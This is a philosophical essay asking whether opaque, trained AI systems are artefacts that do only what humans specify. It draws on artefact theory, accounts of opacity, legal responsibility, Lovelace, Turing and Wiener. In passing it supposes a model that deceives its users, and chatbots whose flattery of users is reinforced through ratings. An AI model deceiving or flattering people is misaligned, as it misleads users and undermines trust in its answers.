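# Are Opaque AI Systems Still Human-Made Artefacts That Do Only What People Specify?

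## The four claims and the terms they use

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that AI agents are tools and that he would resist talk of them as actors with wills of their own, according to Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. An AI agent is an AI model that receives a goal and software tools, such as a web browser, and chooses its own steps towards the goal. The most capable models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training. The engineers who build these networks mostly cannot explain how the weights produce a given answer.

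People disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that a network is a human-made thing like any other, does what people set it to do, wants nothing, and leaves its makers and users answerable, much as a landmine leaves responsibility with whoever lays it. Others answer that training produces behaviour nobody laid down, and that this strains at least part of the picture. The two sides often talk past each other because they treat the picture as a single thesis. It contains four:

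- the artefact claim: AI systems are artefacts, that is, things that people made on purpose;
- the specification claim: they do only what humans specify;
- the no-intent claim: they have no intent or autonomy of their own;
- the responsibility claim: the developers who build them and the deployers who put them to use remain responsible for what they do.

A person can specify what a machine is to do by writing a rule, setting a training objective or giving an instruction, and a system may comply with one of these while breaching another. Intent here means acting in order to bring about an outcome, rather than causing it as a side effect. Weak autonomy means operating without step-by-step human direction. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, the founder of a security company, describes agents this way, saying that people supply the goals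 and the means and the agent decides how to reach the goals. Strong autonomy means choosing one's own ends. AI agents plainly have weak autonomy, so the no-intent claim is worth arguing about only if it concerns intent and strong autonomy.

### Why the claims are independent

A person could reject the no-intent claim for AI systems altogether and still keep the responsibility claim. A guard dog chooses whom to bark at and when to bite, but its owner still answers for the bite. The law can also hold one party responsible for what another person does. As Porter, Ryan and colleagues explain in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), an employer can be liable under vicarious liability for wrongs that an employee commits. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer, told Live Science that she doubts a company can escape responsibility by arguing that its AI acted on its own, an opinion that doesn't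 depend on whether the AI did.

Drugs show that the artefact claim is separate from any claim about understanding. A company can deliberately make a drug to a fixed recipe and sell it for years while nobody knows how it works in the body. The drug is still a manufactured product, though theories of artefacts differ on how much the makers must intend or understand. It may also have side effects that nobody specified, so the artefact claim does not imply the specification claim.

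The fact that nobody specified a machine's behaviour also doesn't show that the machine intended it. A die can land on four without anyone having specified that result, and the die has no intent.

It is less obvious that the responsibility claim could fail while the other three hold. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* gives a case that comes close. Someone presses a button without knowing that it detonates a bomb. The bomb is an artefact, works exactly as its builder specified and intends nothing. The person who pressed the button caused the damage, but that doesn't settle whether they deserve any blame. The builder may well deserve a lot of it. Facts about the machine don't determine which human is responsible for it, or whether a particular human is.

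The claims still affect one another. If a strong form of the specification claim were true, the responsibility claim would be easy to defend, because whoever specifies a result can usually foresee it. If the specification claim is false, the responsibility claim needs other support, such as a duty to test or a legal rule that doesn't require fault.

### What people write, and what training sets

People who make a neural network write its architecture, meaning the general form of the function (how many layers of calculation it has and how the layers connect). They also write an objective, which is a formula that scores how far the outputs fall short, and the procedure by which the computer changes the weights to improve that score. They choose the data. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, lists much the same things but notes that developers do not typically decide the values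 of the weights, and to that extent do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem.

An example small enough to work by hand shows the division. The architecture is y = wx, with a single weight w, and the data are two points, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The objective is mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between wx and y at the two points.

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)²

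The procedure is gradient descent. The computer works out the slope of the error at the current w, which is 5(w − 2), and moves w in the opposite direction by a fixed fraction of that slope, the step size. With a step size of 0.1:

new w = w − 0.1 × 5(w − 2)

If w starts at 0, the slope is −10 and the first step moves w to 1. The slope there is −5, so the second step moves w to 1.5, and the next two move it to 1.75 and 1.875. Each step halves the remaining distance to 2, so after ten steps w is about 1.998. The error falls from 10 to 2.5 after the first step and 0.625 after the second, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

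People typed in the form y = wx, four coordinates, an error formula, a starting value and a step size, but nobody typed in the 2. Those choices still determined the answer completely. Moving the second point to (2, 5) makes the same program settle at 2.4, which gives a line through neither point. Raising the step size to 0.4 with the original data makes w jump between 0 and 4 forever. Human choices determined the weight even though no human chose it, so both sides can cite the example.

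In the toy case, anyone can see from the two points that the answer is 2, and that the 2 is the slope of a line. In a large network, people can't see from the data what the weights will be, or tell from a weight's value what it is for. Zednik points out that the weights interact in nonlinear ways, so even someone who knows every value finds it almost impossible to predict or explain how a particular input becomes a particular output. Developers acknowledge this about their own products. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

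The philosopher Paul Humphreys put the point more strongly, writing that "the details of the internal representations are constructed by the computer, not by humans". He concludes that machine learning pushes scientists out of control of their own science. Ratti (2026) quotes the line in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* but resists that conclusion. Ratti argues that control comes in degrees, and that it grows as people become better able to check that a system meets their standards and to trace how it reached a result. On this account, scientists can keep control over other important components of a system even where they lack it over the learned representations.

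In one of Ratti's examples, a psychiatrist can help engineers pick out meaningful quantities from brain images, such as cortical thickness, and feed those to the network, so anybody in the field can follow what went in. If the network instead builds its own features from the raw pixels, nobody may be able to tell whether they correspond to anything in psychiatry. Ratti also describes "shortcuts". A network might sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer with high accuracy by relying on non-medical information that had slipped into the images by mistake. It would score well on the objective people wrote and the data they assembled, but it would be using a rule that no one wrote.

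### Opacity

A "black box" is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see without seeing why one leads to the other. The more exact term is opacity, and its standard definition comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is opaque to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, which do too many calculations too fast for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

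On this definition, a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time. Zednik illustrates the dependence on the person with a network that helps a bank assess loans. A teller who uses it needs to know what to enter and which output to pass on to the back office. A software engineer who has to improve it needs to identify the internal variables that turn inputs into outputs. The same network can be clear enough for the teller and opaque to the engineer, although the engineer knows far more about it.

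Research can make a model less opaque over time. OpenAI trained small language models with the great majority of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others. One task was to close a string in Python code with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The researchers isolated a handful of components that did this by recording which mark opened the string and copying it to the end. The mechanism still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and it failed when they deleted those few connections. Researchers can now more or less explain that behaviour in that model. They add that their models are much smaller than the leading ones and that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

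In a much-cited 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people can lack knowledge of a system. A company may know how its product works but keep this secret from customers and courts, a problem that disclosure fixes. The information may be public but require expertise the reader lacks, in which case the reader can learn or hire someone. Or the system may remain opaque even to experts who have every file and every relevant skill. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies this third kind as a variant of the opacity Humphreys defined. Only this kind makes AI systems look unlike other complicated products, since a firm with a trade secret still understands its own product.

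*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes opacity from black-boxing, a method in which a scientist deliberately ignores details of a model that seem not to matter for the purpose at hand. Black-boxing is often sensible, but a developer who chose not to examine something has less excuse for not knowing about it than one who could not have examined it.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the phrase "epistemically relevant elements" in Humphreys' definition is unclear. If we divide a simulation into a few large stages, a scientist can know something about each of them, so the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The objection also applies to neural networks. If the relevant elements are the weights, developers can print out every one, and the network is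 transparent to them. It is opaque only if the relevant elements are something else, such as the higher-level patterns that would explain an answer. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, criticises the definition on different grounds, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from limitations of the person examining them.

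Humphreys' version is still more useful for questions of blame, because blame falls on particular people and depends on what they knew when they acted. But Beisbart's objection means that anyone who calls an AI system opaque should state what the person in question does not know.

### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed that "responsible" has several meanings with a story, which Johnson reproduces, about a sea captain who got drunk every night and lost his ship with everyone aboard. As captain, he was responsible for the passengers' safety. He held the winter storms responsible for the loss. A court found him criminally responsible, doctors had judged him sane and so responsible for his actions, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Hart sorted such uses into role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Porter and colleagues adapt the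 list for AI. They assume that the humans involved have the mental capacity to answer for their acts, and they treat moral responsibility as a separate category.

Suppose that a hospital uses the cancer classifier with the hidden shortcut, and it misses a tumour.

Causal responsibility is the broadest sense. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The developer's choice of images and the hospital's decision to rely on the output both qualify. The output itself also qualifies, because things and events can be causes as well as people.

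Role responsibility covers the tasks and the moral or legal duties that go with a position. These duties exist before anything goes wrong. For example, the developer may have had a duty to test the classifier on images from other hospitals, and the doctor may have had a duty to look at the scan.

Liability is exposure to a legal sanction, and its conditions depend on the branch of law. A crime normally requires both a forbidden act and a mental element such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. In the common-law countries that Porter and colleagues describe, negligence requires that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of the duty. Strict liability does not require fault. In Johnson's example, a company that did everything possible to make a product safe must still pay for the harm that a defect caused.

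A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they were a cause of it, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Porter and colleagues add that a person is to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

Opacity affects some of these more than others. It doesn't change the causal facts or remove a duty to test, and strict liability applies regardless of what the maker understood. Opacity can weaken claims of moral responsibility, mainly because they require foresight, and legal claims that depend on what a defendant knew or should have known. Even then its effect is limited, because a developer who doesn't know which weights encode a shortcut can still foresee that an image classifier will sometimes rely on the wrong features.

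Porter and colleagues also assume from the start that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks but cannot be legally or morally responsible. They base this assumption on current law and on the view that AI systems cannot choose to act differently. Citing their scheme as evidence for the no-intent claim would therefore be circular.

### What could test each claim

The artefact claim depends mostly on conceptual argument. Facts about training are relevant, but two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether making something on purpose requires understanding it.

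Experiments test the specification claim most directly, because researchers can write down the rules, the objective and the instructions for a model in advance and then compare its behaviour with each. Recorded incidents also provide evidence, but it is harder to interpret because the instructions may be vague or the logs incomplete.

Testing the no-intent claim first requires deciding what would count as intent in a machine. Experiments can then help distinguish an aim from a side effect. If a model does something only when it serves a goal, and stops or changes course when it no longer serves that goal, that is some evidence that the behaviour was a means to an end. Observation alone will show autonomy in the weak sense, but will not easily show that a system chose its own ends.

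The responsibility claim needs different evidence for each sense of "responsibility". Incident investigations can establish causes. Contracts, professional standards and regulations show who had which duties, and statutes and court rulings determine liability. Moral responsibility is a matter for argument. Surveys can show whom people blame, but those judgements can be mistaken.

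## What makes a thing an artefact, and whether trained networks qualify

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard philosophical definition of an artefact as an object that someone made intentionally for some purpose. The definition has three conditions. The maker must have meant to produce the thing, so a woodcarver's shavings are not artefacts. The maker must have modified some material, which excludes a stick that someone picks up and throws for a dog. The maker must also have had a purpose, which excludes the scraps left when someone tears up a sheet of paper for no particular reason.

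A trained language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, meets all three conditions. Its developers intend to produce it. They start with a network whose weights are random numbers and run a program that changes them. They make it for purposes such as answering questions or writing code. Philosophers who use this definition often extend it to abstract things, including software, so a list of numbers can count as modified material.

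The definition doesn't require understanding, so on this version the artefact claim is true, though fairly trivial. But some philosophers who have tried to explain what "made intentionally" involves say it requires knowledge, and they disagree about how much.

### What the maker has to know

In the 2011 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Artifact* (1999), Risto Hilpinen says that an object is an artefact if and only if it has an author, and its existence and some of its properties depend on that author's intention to make an object of a certain kind. The object's intended character consists of the descriptions the author has in mind. Its actual character is everything that is true of it, which is always much richer. In another edition of the entry, Hilpinen adds that the object must satisfy at least one description in the author's intention that identifies what sort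 of thing it is (such as "chair", but not "red thing"), and that the author must accept it as satisfying one.

So on Hilpinen's account, an artefact's author needs to know what sort of thing they want to make and to recognise it when they have made it. A developer meets this condition by setting out to make a model that answers questions in English, testing the result and accepting it. If the model also invents sources, it is a bad model but still an artefact. Hilpinen even allows that someone can make an artefact while playing with materials, with no particular type of object in mind, provided they perform each step intentionally.

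He also holds that authorship comes in degrees, which fits language models rather well. He borrows a scale from the thirteenth-century philosopher Bonaventure, who distinguished a scribe who copies a book, a compiler who combines other people's texts, a commentator who adds explanations, and an author who writes mainly his own work. A language model exists only because its developers intended to make one, but much of what it can output about chess openings or tax law depends on text by people who never thought about the model. So the developers are full authors of the model's existence but closer to compilers of much of its content.

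Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, sets a stricter condition, that a thing belongs to an artefact kind K only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a K. To have that intention, the maker needs a substantive concept of what Ks are and must intend to realise it by giving the object the relevant features. If there were earlier makers of Ks, the concept must largely match that of some group of them. A potter who tries to make a cup but sprays wet clay over the walls has not made a cup, while one whose pot comes off the wheel with a gap that lets the water out has made a lousy cup. Someone who heaps up a little dirt and calls it a chair has not made a chair, because they don't have the concept.

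On Thomasson's account, the makers of a kind K therefore can't all be ignorant, or badly wrong, about what it takes to be a K. This guarantee doesn't cover causal facts. People who knew what a printing press was still had to find out how it would affect religion in Europe. Similarly, developers can know what a language model is supposed to be without knowing which weights make it rhyme.

On Thomasson's account, developers can count as giving a model its features even though a program changes the weights. She counts as makers all those responsible for production, whether or not they handle the object. This includes the designers of manufacturing machinery, and even customers who order goods under a quite specific description. A developer who sets up a training run is at least as involved as a customer placing an order.

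On Thomasson's account, whether a model qualifies depends on the kind of artefact it is supposed to be. "Language model" qualifies easily. "General intelligence" may not, even though some companies say they are trying to build one. Thomasson imagines an inventor who claims to be making a "whitzool" but, when asked what that is, can only reply "One of these". She treats this as a bad joke, since the inventor has no standard by which the result could succeed or fail. A company that can't say what would count as a general intelligence is in a similar position. If it produced one, the result would be an artefact under the description "language model", but nobody would have made it as a general intelligence. Similarly, factory seconds are artefacts though nobody intended them to be seconds, and a model that deceives its users can be an artefact even if nobody set out to make it deceptive. Güngör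 (2023) proposes that there are several correct ways of grouping things into artefact kinds, in which case we shouldn't expect one right answer to what kind a model belongs to.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from what people do with things. Their central notion is a use plan, a series of considered actions, including the handling of objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. Pouring water into the coffee pot and filling the filter with grounds belong to the use plan for making coffee. A designer can ascribe a function to an object when four conditions hold:

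- they believe that the object has the relevant capacity;
- they believe that the plan works partly because of it;
- they can justify both beliefs;
- they have communicated the plan and these beliefs to other people.

Houkes and Vermaas admit that defining artefacts by use plans alone would include far too much. Running water would be an artefact whenever someone washes their hair, and so would Jupiter when engineers use its gravity to speed up a probe. Even a taxi driver would count, since passengers use drivers to reach their hotels. Their final definition therefore requires that someone intentionally produced the object for a purpose, and that the object figures in a communicated use plan in which people justifiably ascribe a function to it. The maker's purpose can differ from the user's. For example, a factory may make an aspirin tablet as a painkiller, and a patient may take it to prevent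 blood clots.

A language model could fail to count as an artefact on Houkes and Vermaas's account, depending on what "justifiably" requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the justification requires knowledge of the causal roles of the object's physical and chemical capacities. If that means knowing the mechanism inside, developers can't supply it for most of what a language model does. If a good record of tests is enough, the model is an artefact for the uses that people have tested. A newly trained model that nobody has tried out is not yet an artefact on either reading, whereas on the standard definition it is one as soon as training ends. Houkes and Vermaas also note that a phone with ever more features has either many definite use plans or no clear one. This is even truer of a chatbot, because users think up new plans for it every day, mostly without evidence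 that the plans work.

Lynne Rudder Baker, whose view the encyclopedia also describes, requires the maker to have practical knowledge. Someone who makes a stop sign must understand what stop signs are for, know how to construct one, intend to do so and more or less succeed. Developers couldn't write down a language model's weights by hand, but they know how to run a process that reliably produces a model. That seems to count as knowing how to construct one, just as people knew how to make leavened bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

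Preston defends an account of function that doesn't rest on intentions. A thing's proper function is the effect for which people have kept reproducing things of its type. Plates are for holding food because that is why people go on making plates. A thing can also have a system function, the causal role it plays in some arrangement, as when a plate sits under a potted plant. Human purposes have a part in this history of reproduction, but Preston thinks a culture reproduces the purposes along with the plates. In a review of her book, also titled *A Philosophy of Material Culture*, Allen picks out one of her objections to the usual view that intentions fix function. Designers, producers and users may want different things, so it is unclear whose intention counts.

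On Preston's account, a maker doesn't need any particular knowledge of how the thing works. The first chatbot of a truly new type would have had no proper function, because it had no predecessors, but later ones do. Suppose users give high ratings to answers that flatter them, and companies keep training new models on those ratings. Flattery is then one of the effects for which people reproduce chatbots, so on Preston's view it is arguably part of what chatbots are for, even if every developer regrets it. Hilpinen's and Thomasson's views don't have this consequence. If function comes from the maker's intention, the same flattery is a defect. The accounts agree that the model is an artefact but disagree about whether it is working properly.

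### Dogs, aspirin, an antenna and English

Breeding is probably the oldest practice that resembles training, since breeders also get what they want by selecting among variants. The anthropologist Dan Sperber calls domesticated plants and animals "biological artifacts", but he thinks they show that there is no sharp line between nature and culture. He points out that seedless grapes, which look purely artificial because they can no longer spread seeds, still help the vine reproduce, because people who want the fruit propagate the vine from cuttings.

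The first people who fed wolves presumably had no concept of a dog, so on Thomasson's account they can't have made one. A modern breeder working towards a written breed standard does have such a concept, and chooses matings to realise it. If that is enough to make a pedigree sheepdog an artefact, a language model qualifies more easily, because its developer starts with random numbers and a program rather than with animals that already live, feel and reproduce without help.

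Aspirin tests the strict reading of Houkes and Vermaas, on which justifying a use plan requires knowledge of the mechanism. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but its mechanism was unknown until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. The strict reading therefore implies that aspirin tablets became artefacts only after some seventy years, without any change in how anyone made or took them, which is hard to believe. Doctors already had good evidence that the tablets relieved pain, and it seems right to let that evidence justify the use plan. If so, test results must also be able to justify a use plan for a language model. Such evidence is easier to gather for aspirin, though, because a painkiller has a few uses that doctors can study for decades, while a chatbot has an enormous number.

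NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006, carried antennas whose shape no person had drawn. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and their colleagues wrote a program that generated candidate wire shapes, simulated how each would radiate, scored the results against the mission's requirements and bred new candidates from the best ones. When the planned orbit changed, they changed the requirements and ran the program again. The resulting antenna, which looks like a bent paper clip, is clearly an artefact, so a thing can be an artefact even if no human conceived its form.

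The antenna is not opaque in the way a language model is. Nobody designed its shape, but engineers can use ordinary antenna physics to explain how it radiates. Aspirin before 1971 was the reverse, because chemists knew its exact structure but couldn't explain its effect. Language models have both an undesigned form and unexplained behaviour. If neither feature alone disqualifies a thing as an artefact, it is difficult to see why the two together should.

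Natural languages and markets are harder to classify. Both come from what people do, but often nobody set out to make them. Thomasson compares them to a path that people wear across a field by taking the shortest route, and a village that grows up because different people build houses, shops and streets. Following Hilpinen, she says that such things are strictly speaking not artefacts unless somebody intended to make them under some description. But some languages and markets were made deliberately, such as New Norwegian, which the poet Ivar Aasen put together in the nineteenth century, and stock exchanges set up by founders. Recessions are even less like artefacts, because although they depend on what people believe about money, they can happen in a society where nobody has the idea of a recession.

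A company meant to make the language model, so the model as a whole isn't like a path, but many of its particular behaviours are. They result from human activity, including the writing of billions of sentences, yet nobody intended them under any description. It therefore seems fair to call the model an artefact that contains a great deal nobody made on purpose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a garden path that appears by accident becomes an artefact when the owner notices it and likes it, or only when the owner starts sweeping it. The same question arises for AI models because developers often discover during testing that a model can do something they hadn't planned for. Hilpinen's answer depends on the content of the author's final intentions, which may change during the work. By that rule, a developer who finds that a model can translate Welsh, decides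 to keep the ability and releases the model as a translator has made a translator. The rule is harder to apply when a developer finds a harmful habit and releases the model anyway, since they may accept the model without wanting the habit.

Sperber draws a more radical conclusion from examples like these. He argues that intention, modification and function all vary by degrees, so there is no useful way to define "artefact" as a theoretical term. He may be right, but that would not help anyone who wants to deny that language models are artefacts, because they are well towards the manufactured end of all three scales. His view does suggest that we should ask what we need the term for before arguing about what it applies to.

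### "Grown, not built"

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, with the saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, where people set the conditions but can't predict or easily explain the structure that results. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter titled "Grown, Not Crafted", argue that engineers understand the process that produces an AI but not the AI itself.

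Aristotle's account of making offers an argument against calling trained networks artefacts. He held that a crafted thing originates in its form as it exists in the maker's mind. An architect, for example, has the form of a house in mind before the house exists. Nobody at an AI company has had the form of a language model in mind, if the form includes how its parts work. They had in mind a training procedure and the output they hoped to get. So if Aristotle is right about making, they arranged for the model to come about but didn't make it.

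Preston would reject the premise. Allen reports that she calls the picture of a planner who has an idea and then imposes it on matter "Centralized Control", and thinks it is false even of ordinary skilled work, which is full of improvisation. Drawing on the anthropologist Tim Ingold, she also blurs the line between growing and making. If she is right, hardly anything is an artefact by the Aristotelian test, so failing it doesn't set language models apart. But training a model still differs from improvised craft, because a potter can see and feel what each movement does to the clay and correct the next one, while a developer sees test scores and can't tell what a change in the weights did by looking at it.

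The difference is real, but Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares don't use it to deny that companies make these systems on purpose. Amodei uses the phrase "more than", and Yudkowsky and Soares have the word "builds" in their title. They do deny that developers have what engineers usually have, a plan specifying what each part is for, so that someone can trace a fault to a part and replace it. That is a claim about engineering, and it doesn't refute the claim that these systems are artefacts.

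The comparison with plants also understates the developers' role, because they have much more control over the process than a gardener has. Developers write the architecture, choose the data, return to saved copies when a run goes badly, and duplicate the finished model exactly. A gardener doesn't write the seed's genome and can't return an oak to an earlier stage to regrow it in different soil.

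The "grown" view does undermine an inference people often draw from the word "artefact", that whoever made the thing must know how it works. Of these accounts, only Houkes and Vermaas's supports that inference, and only on its strictest reading. On Thomasson's account, makers have secure knowledge of what it takes to be a language model, but that knowledge doesn't explain why a particular model gave bad advice.

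### Manufacture, minds and moral status

Some people think that if a language model is an artefact, it can't have a mind and nobody can wrong it. One argument for this is also Aristotelian: natural things have their origin in themselves, whereas artefacts get theirs from a craftsperson, so perhaps an artefact has no good of its own and exists only for its owner's purposes. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, reached a similar practical conclusion in 2010 when she argued that people should treat robots as tools they own, but she relies heavily on what people choose to build and who should answer for it.

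According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen holds that living organisms exist but that tables, computers and other inanimate objects do not. There are only particles in various arrangements. It would follow that there is no computer to have a mind. His reason is that computers aren't alive, not that people made them, since he also denies the existence of stones, which nobody made.

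Bred animals are a problem for anyone who thinks that being manufactured settles whether a thing can be wronged. If a pedigree sheepdog is an artefact, then some artefacts feel pain and people can treat them cruelly. A defender of the view can reply that breeders didn't give sheepdogs the capacity to feel, since their wild ancestors already had it. That reply wouldn't work if chemists assembled a puppy from bottled molecules, matching an ordinary puppy cell for cell. They would have made it on purpose, with a substantive concept of what they were making, yet it would be very odd to conclude that kicking it is fine. Baker makes a related point when she argues that genetic engineering casts doubt on the contrast between natural and artificial things.

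Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza gave the general version of this argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). Their first premise is that if one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another doesn't, there must be some relevant difference between them. Their second is that there could be artificial intelligences that differ from humans in no relevant respect. It follows that some possible artificial intelligences would deserve the same consideration as humans. They think the relevant differences are psychological and social, so a being's origin doesn't matter in itself.

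An opponent is most likely to reject the second premise on the grounds that only living tissue can support experience, so no computer program could be like us in the way that matters. That may be true, but the test would then be biology rather than whether something was made, so the chemists' puppy would pass and a stone would fail. The conclusion is also only about possible systems. It gives no reason to think that any present language model has experiences, and someone who is sure that none does can accept the whole argument.

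Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that making a being with a mind like ours would increase people's obligations to it. They would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they would be responsible for its existence and, to a large extent, for what it is like. The relation would be closer to that between parent and child. Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the reply that such a being would be in its maker's debt, so that a maker tired of paying for its upkeep could fairly switch it off because it has already had more life than it would otherwise have had. They compare this to a couple who have a child on the understanding that they will kill it painlessly at the age of nine. Killing the child would still be murder, even though the child would not have existed without that plan.

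Opacity affects one part of Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument. They base the extra duty partly on the maker's control over the creature's character, and developers of neural networks have less control than a designer who chose each trait. In this respect, developers are more like ordinary parents, who have duties to their children even though they don't choose their temperaments.

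## Whether a machine does only what humans specify

The claim that a machine does only what humans specify is much older than neural networks. People usually trace it to Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician who in 1843 translated an article about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine and added long notes. The Engine, which Babbage never built, was a design for a general-purpose mechanical computer controlled by punched cards. *Reading Note G* explains that her last note, Note G, includes a sequence of steps for the Engine that people now call the first computer program.

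Lovelace opens Note G by warning against exaggerated ideas of the Engine's powers. In the version on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, she writes that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow a mathematical analysis but couldn't anticipate mathematical truths, and that its job was to help people use what they already knew.

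Lovelace expected the Engine to produce results that people did not know in advance, though these lines can suggest otherwise when read alone. In the preceding note, Note F, she points out that the Engine can solve a formula nobody has worked out, as long as people know the series of operations to go through. She shows how three cards, used repeatedly, could do the work of 330 in eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations. She also mentions about 295 numbers that astronomers had calculated to describe disturbances in the moon's orbit. The published calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of them and gave opposite signs for fourteen. An engine that followed the right steps would remove the errors of calculation, and the people who gave the order would learn the answers from it.

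Lovelace's claim was about knowing how to get a result, and she didn't think people had to foresee it. She wrote that the Analytical Engine can do whatever we can order it to do, but she didn't write that it can do *only* that. Later readers added the "only", though her remarks about originating and anticipating give them some support.

### Turing's two replies

Alan Turing discussed "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in a 1950 article on whether machines can think. He agreed that she had no evidence that the Engine could originate anything. But the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital computer. If any digital computer could originate something, so could the Engine.

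Turing then took the objection to mean that a machine can never surprise us, and replied that machines surprised him all the time. He would estimate what a machine was going to do, forget that he had taken a shortcut in the calculation, and turn out to be wrong. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Elsewhere in the article he described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another one within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. The program didn't learn, and Turing had set it up himself, but nobody who saw only its answers could predict the next one.

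The usual objection is that surprise is a fact about the observer. Delacroix argues in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* that Turing changed the subject when he replaced Lovelace's question of whether machines can originate anything with the question of whether they can surprise us. People constantly fail to anticipate things because they can store and process only so much information. Even a surprise that makes us rethink how we understand the world can come from something that originates nothing, such as a rainbow.

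Delacroix's main example is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that learned to play the board game Go. In a 2016 match it played a move, known as move 37, whose value no expert had anticipated. But the move was one of many that the rules allowed, and it mattered only because it upset strategic assumptions that experts shared, so people who didn't play Go had no reason to find it surprising. Delacroix says that the program had "operational" autonomy, like that of a pupil who has mastered long division, and that originality requires being able to reinterpret the expectations one has been given.

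Turing expected a critic to say that any surprise he got from a machine came from a creative act in his own mind. He answered that noticing a surprise from a person or a book takes just as much creativity. That seems fair, but it supports Delacroix's argument, because it means a surprise never shows that its source originated anything.

Delacroix may be right about originality, but that wouldn't show that machines do only what humans specify, because a move can be unoriginal without anyone having specified it. AlphaGo's developers didn't tell it to play move 37, and they couldn't have worked out for themselves that it was a good move. Surprise is a fact about the observer, but the developers are the observers here, so if a machine's output surprises them, they didn't foresee it.

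Turing's other reply was that a machine can learn. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines matter to Turing because of Lovelace's objection. Turing proposed writing a simple program, like a child's mind, and then educating it, partly with reward and punishment signals that make the preceding behaviour more or less likely to recur. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine but still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

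He also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes only less basic rules, while the basic ones stay fixed. In the line-fitting example from the first section, the rule for adjusting w stayed fixed while w changed. This reply is stronger than the one about surprise because it concerns what people gave the machine, not just how well they could predict what it would do.

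### Wiener and Samuel

By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers well enough to beat him. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed IBM's checkers machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960.

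Wiener explained how such a program works. It gives each possible move a score by adding up several factors, roughly like this:

score = a × (pieces gained) + b × (control of the board) + c × (mobility)

A simple program keeps the values a, b and c fixed, and opponents soon learn how it plays. A learning program uses factors that people chose, but it finds its own values for them. From time to time it stops, reviews the games it has played, and works out which values would have fitted its wins better than its losses, then plays on with those. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs were clearly better than the people who had programmed them.

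Wiener concluded that the makers of these programs did not have fully effective control over them, and he rejected the common view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He conceded that people may in principle eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might not do so until years after it had finished its task. A driver's ability to stop a car is no use if the car hits the wall before the driver reacts. Similarly, people may be able to turn a machine off but not know that they need to. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't feel their body's position.

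Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine isn't a genie, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces nothing that people haven't put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or think human will is an illusion.

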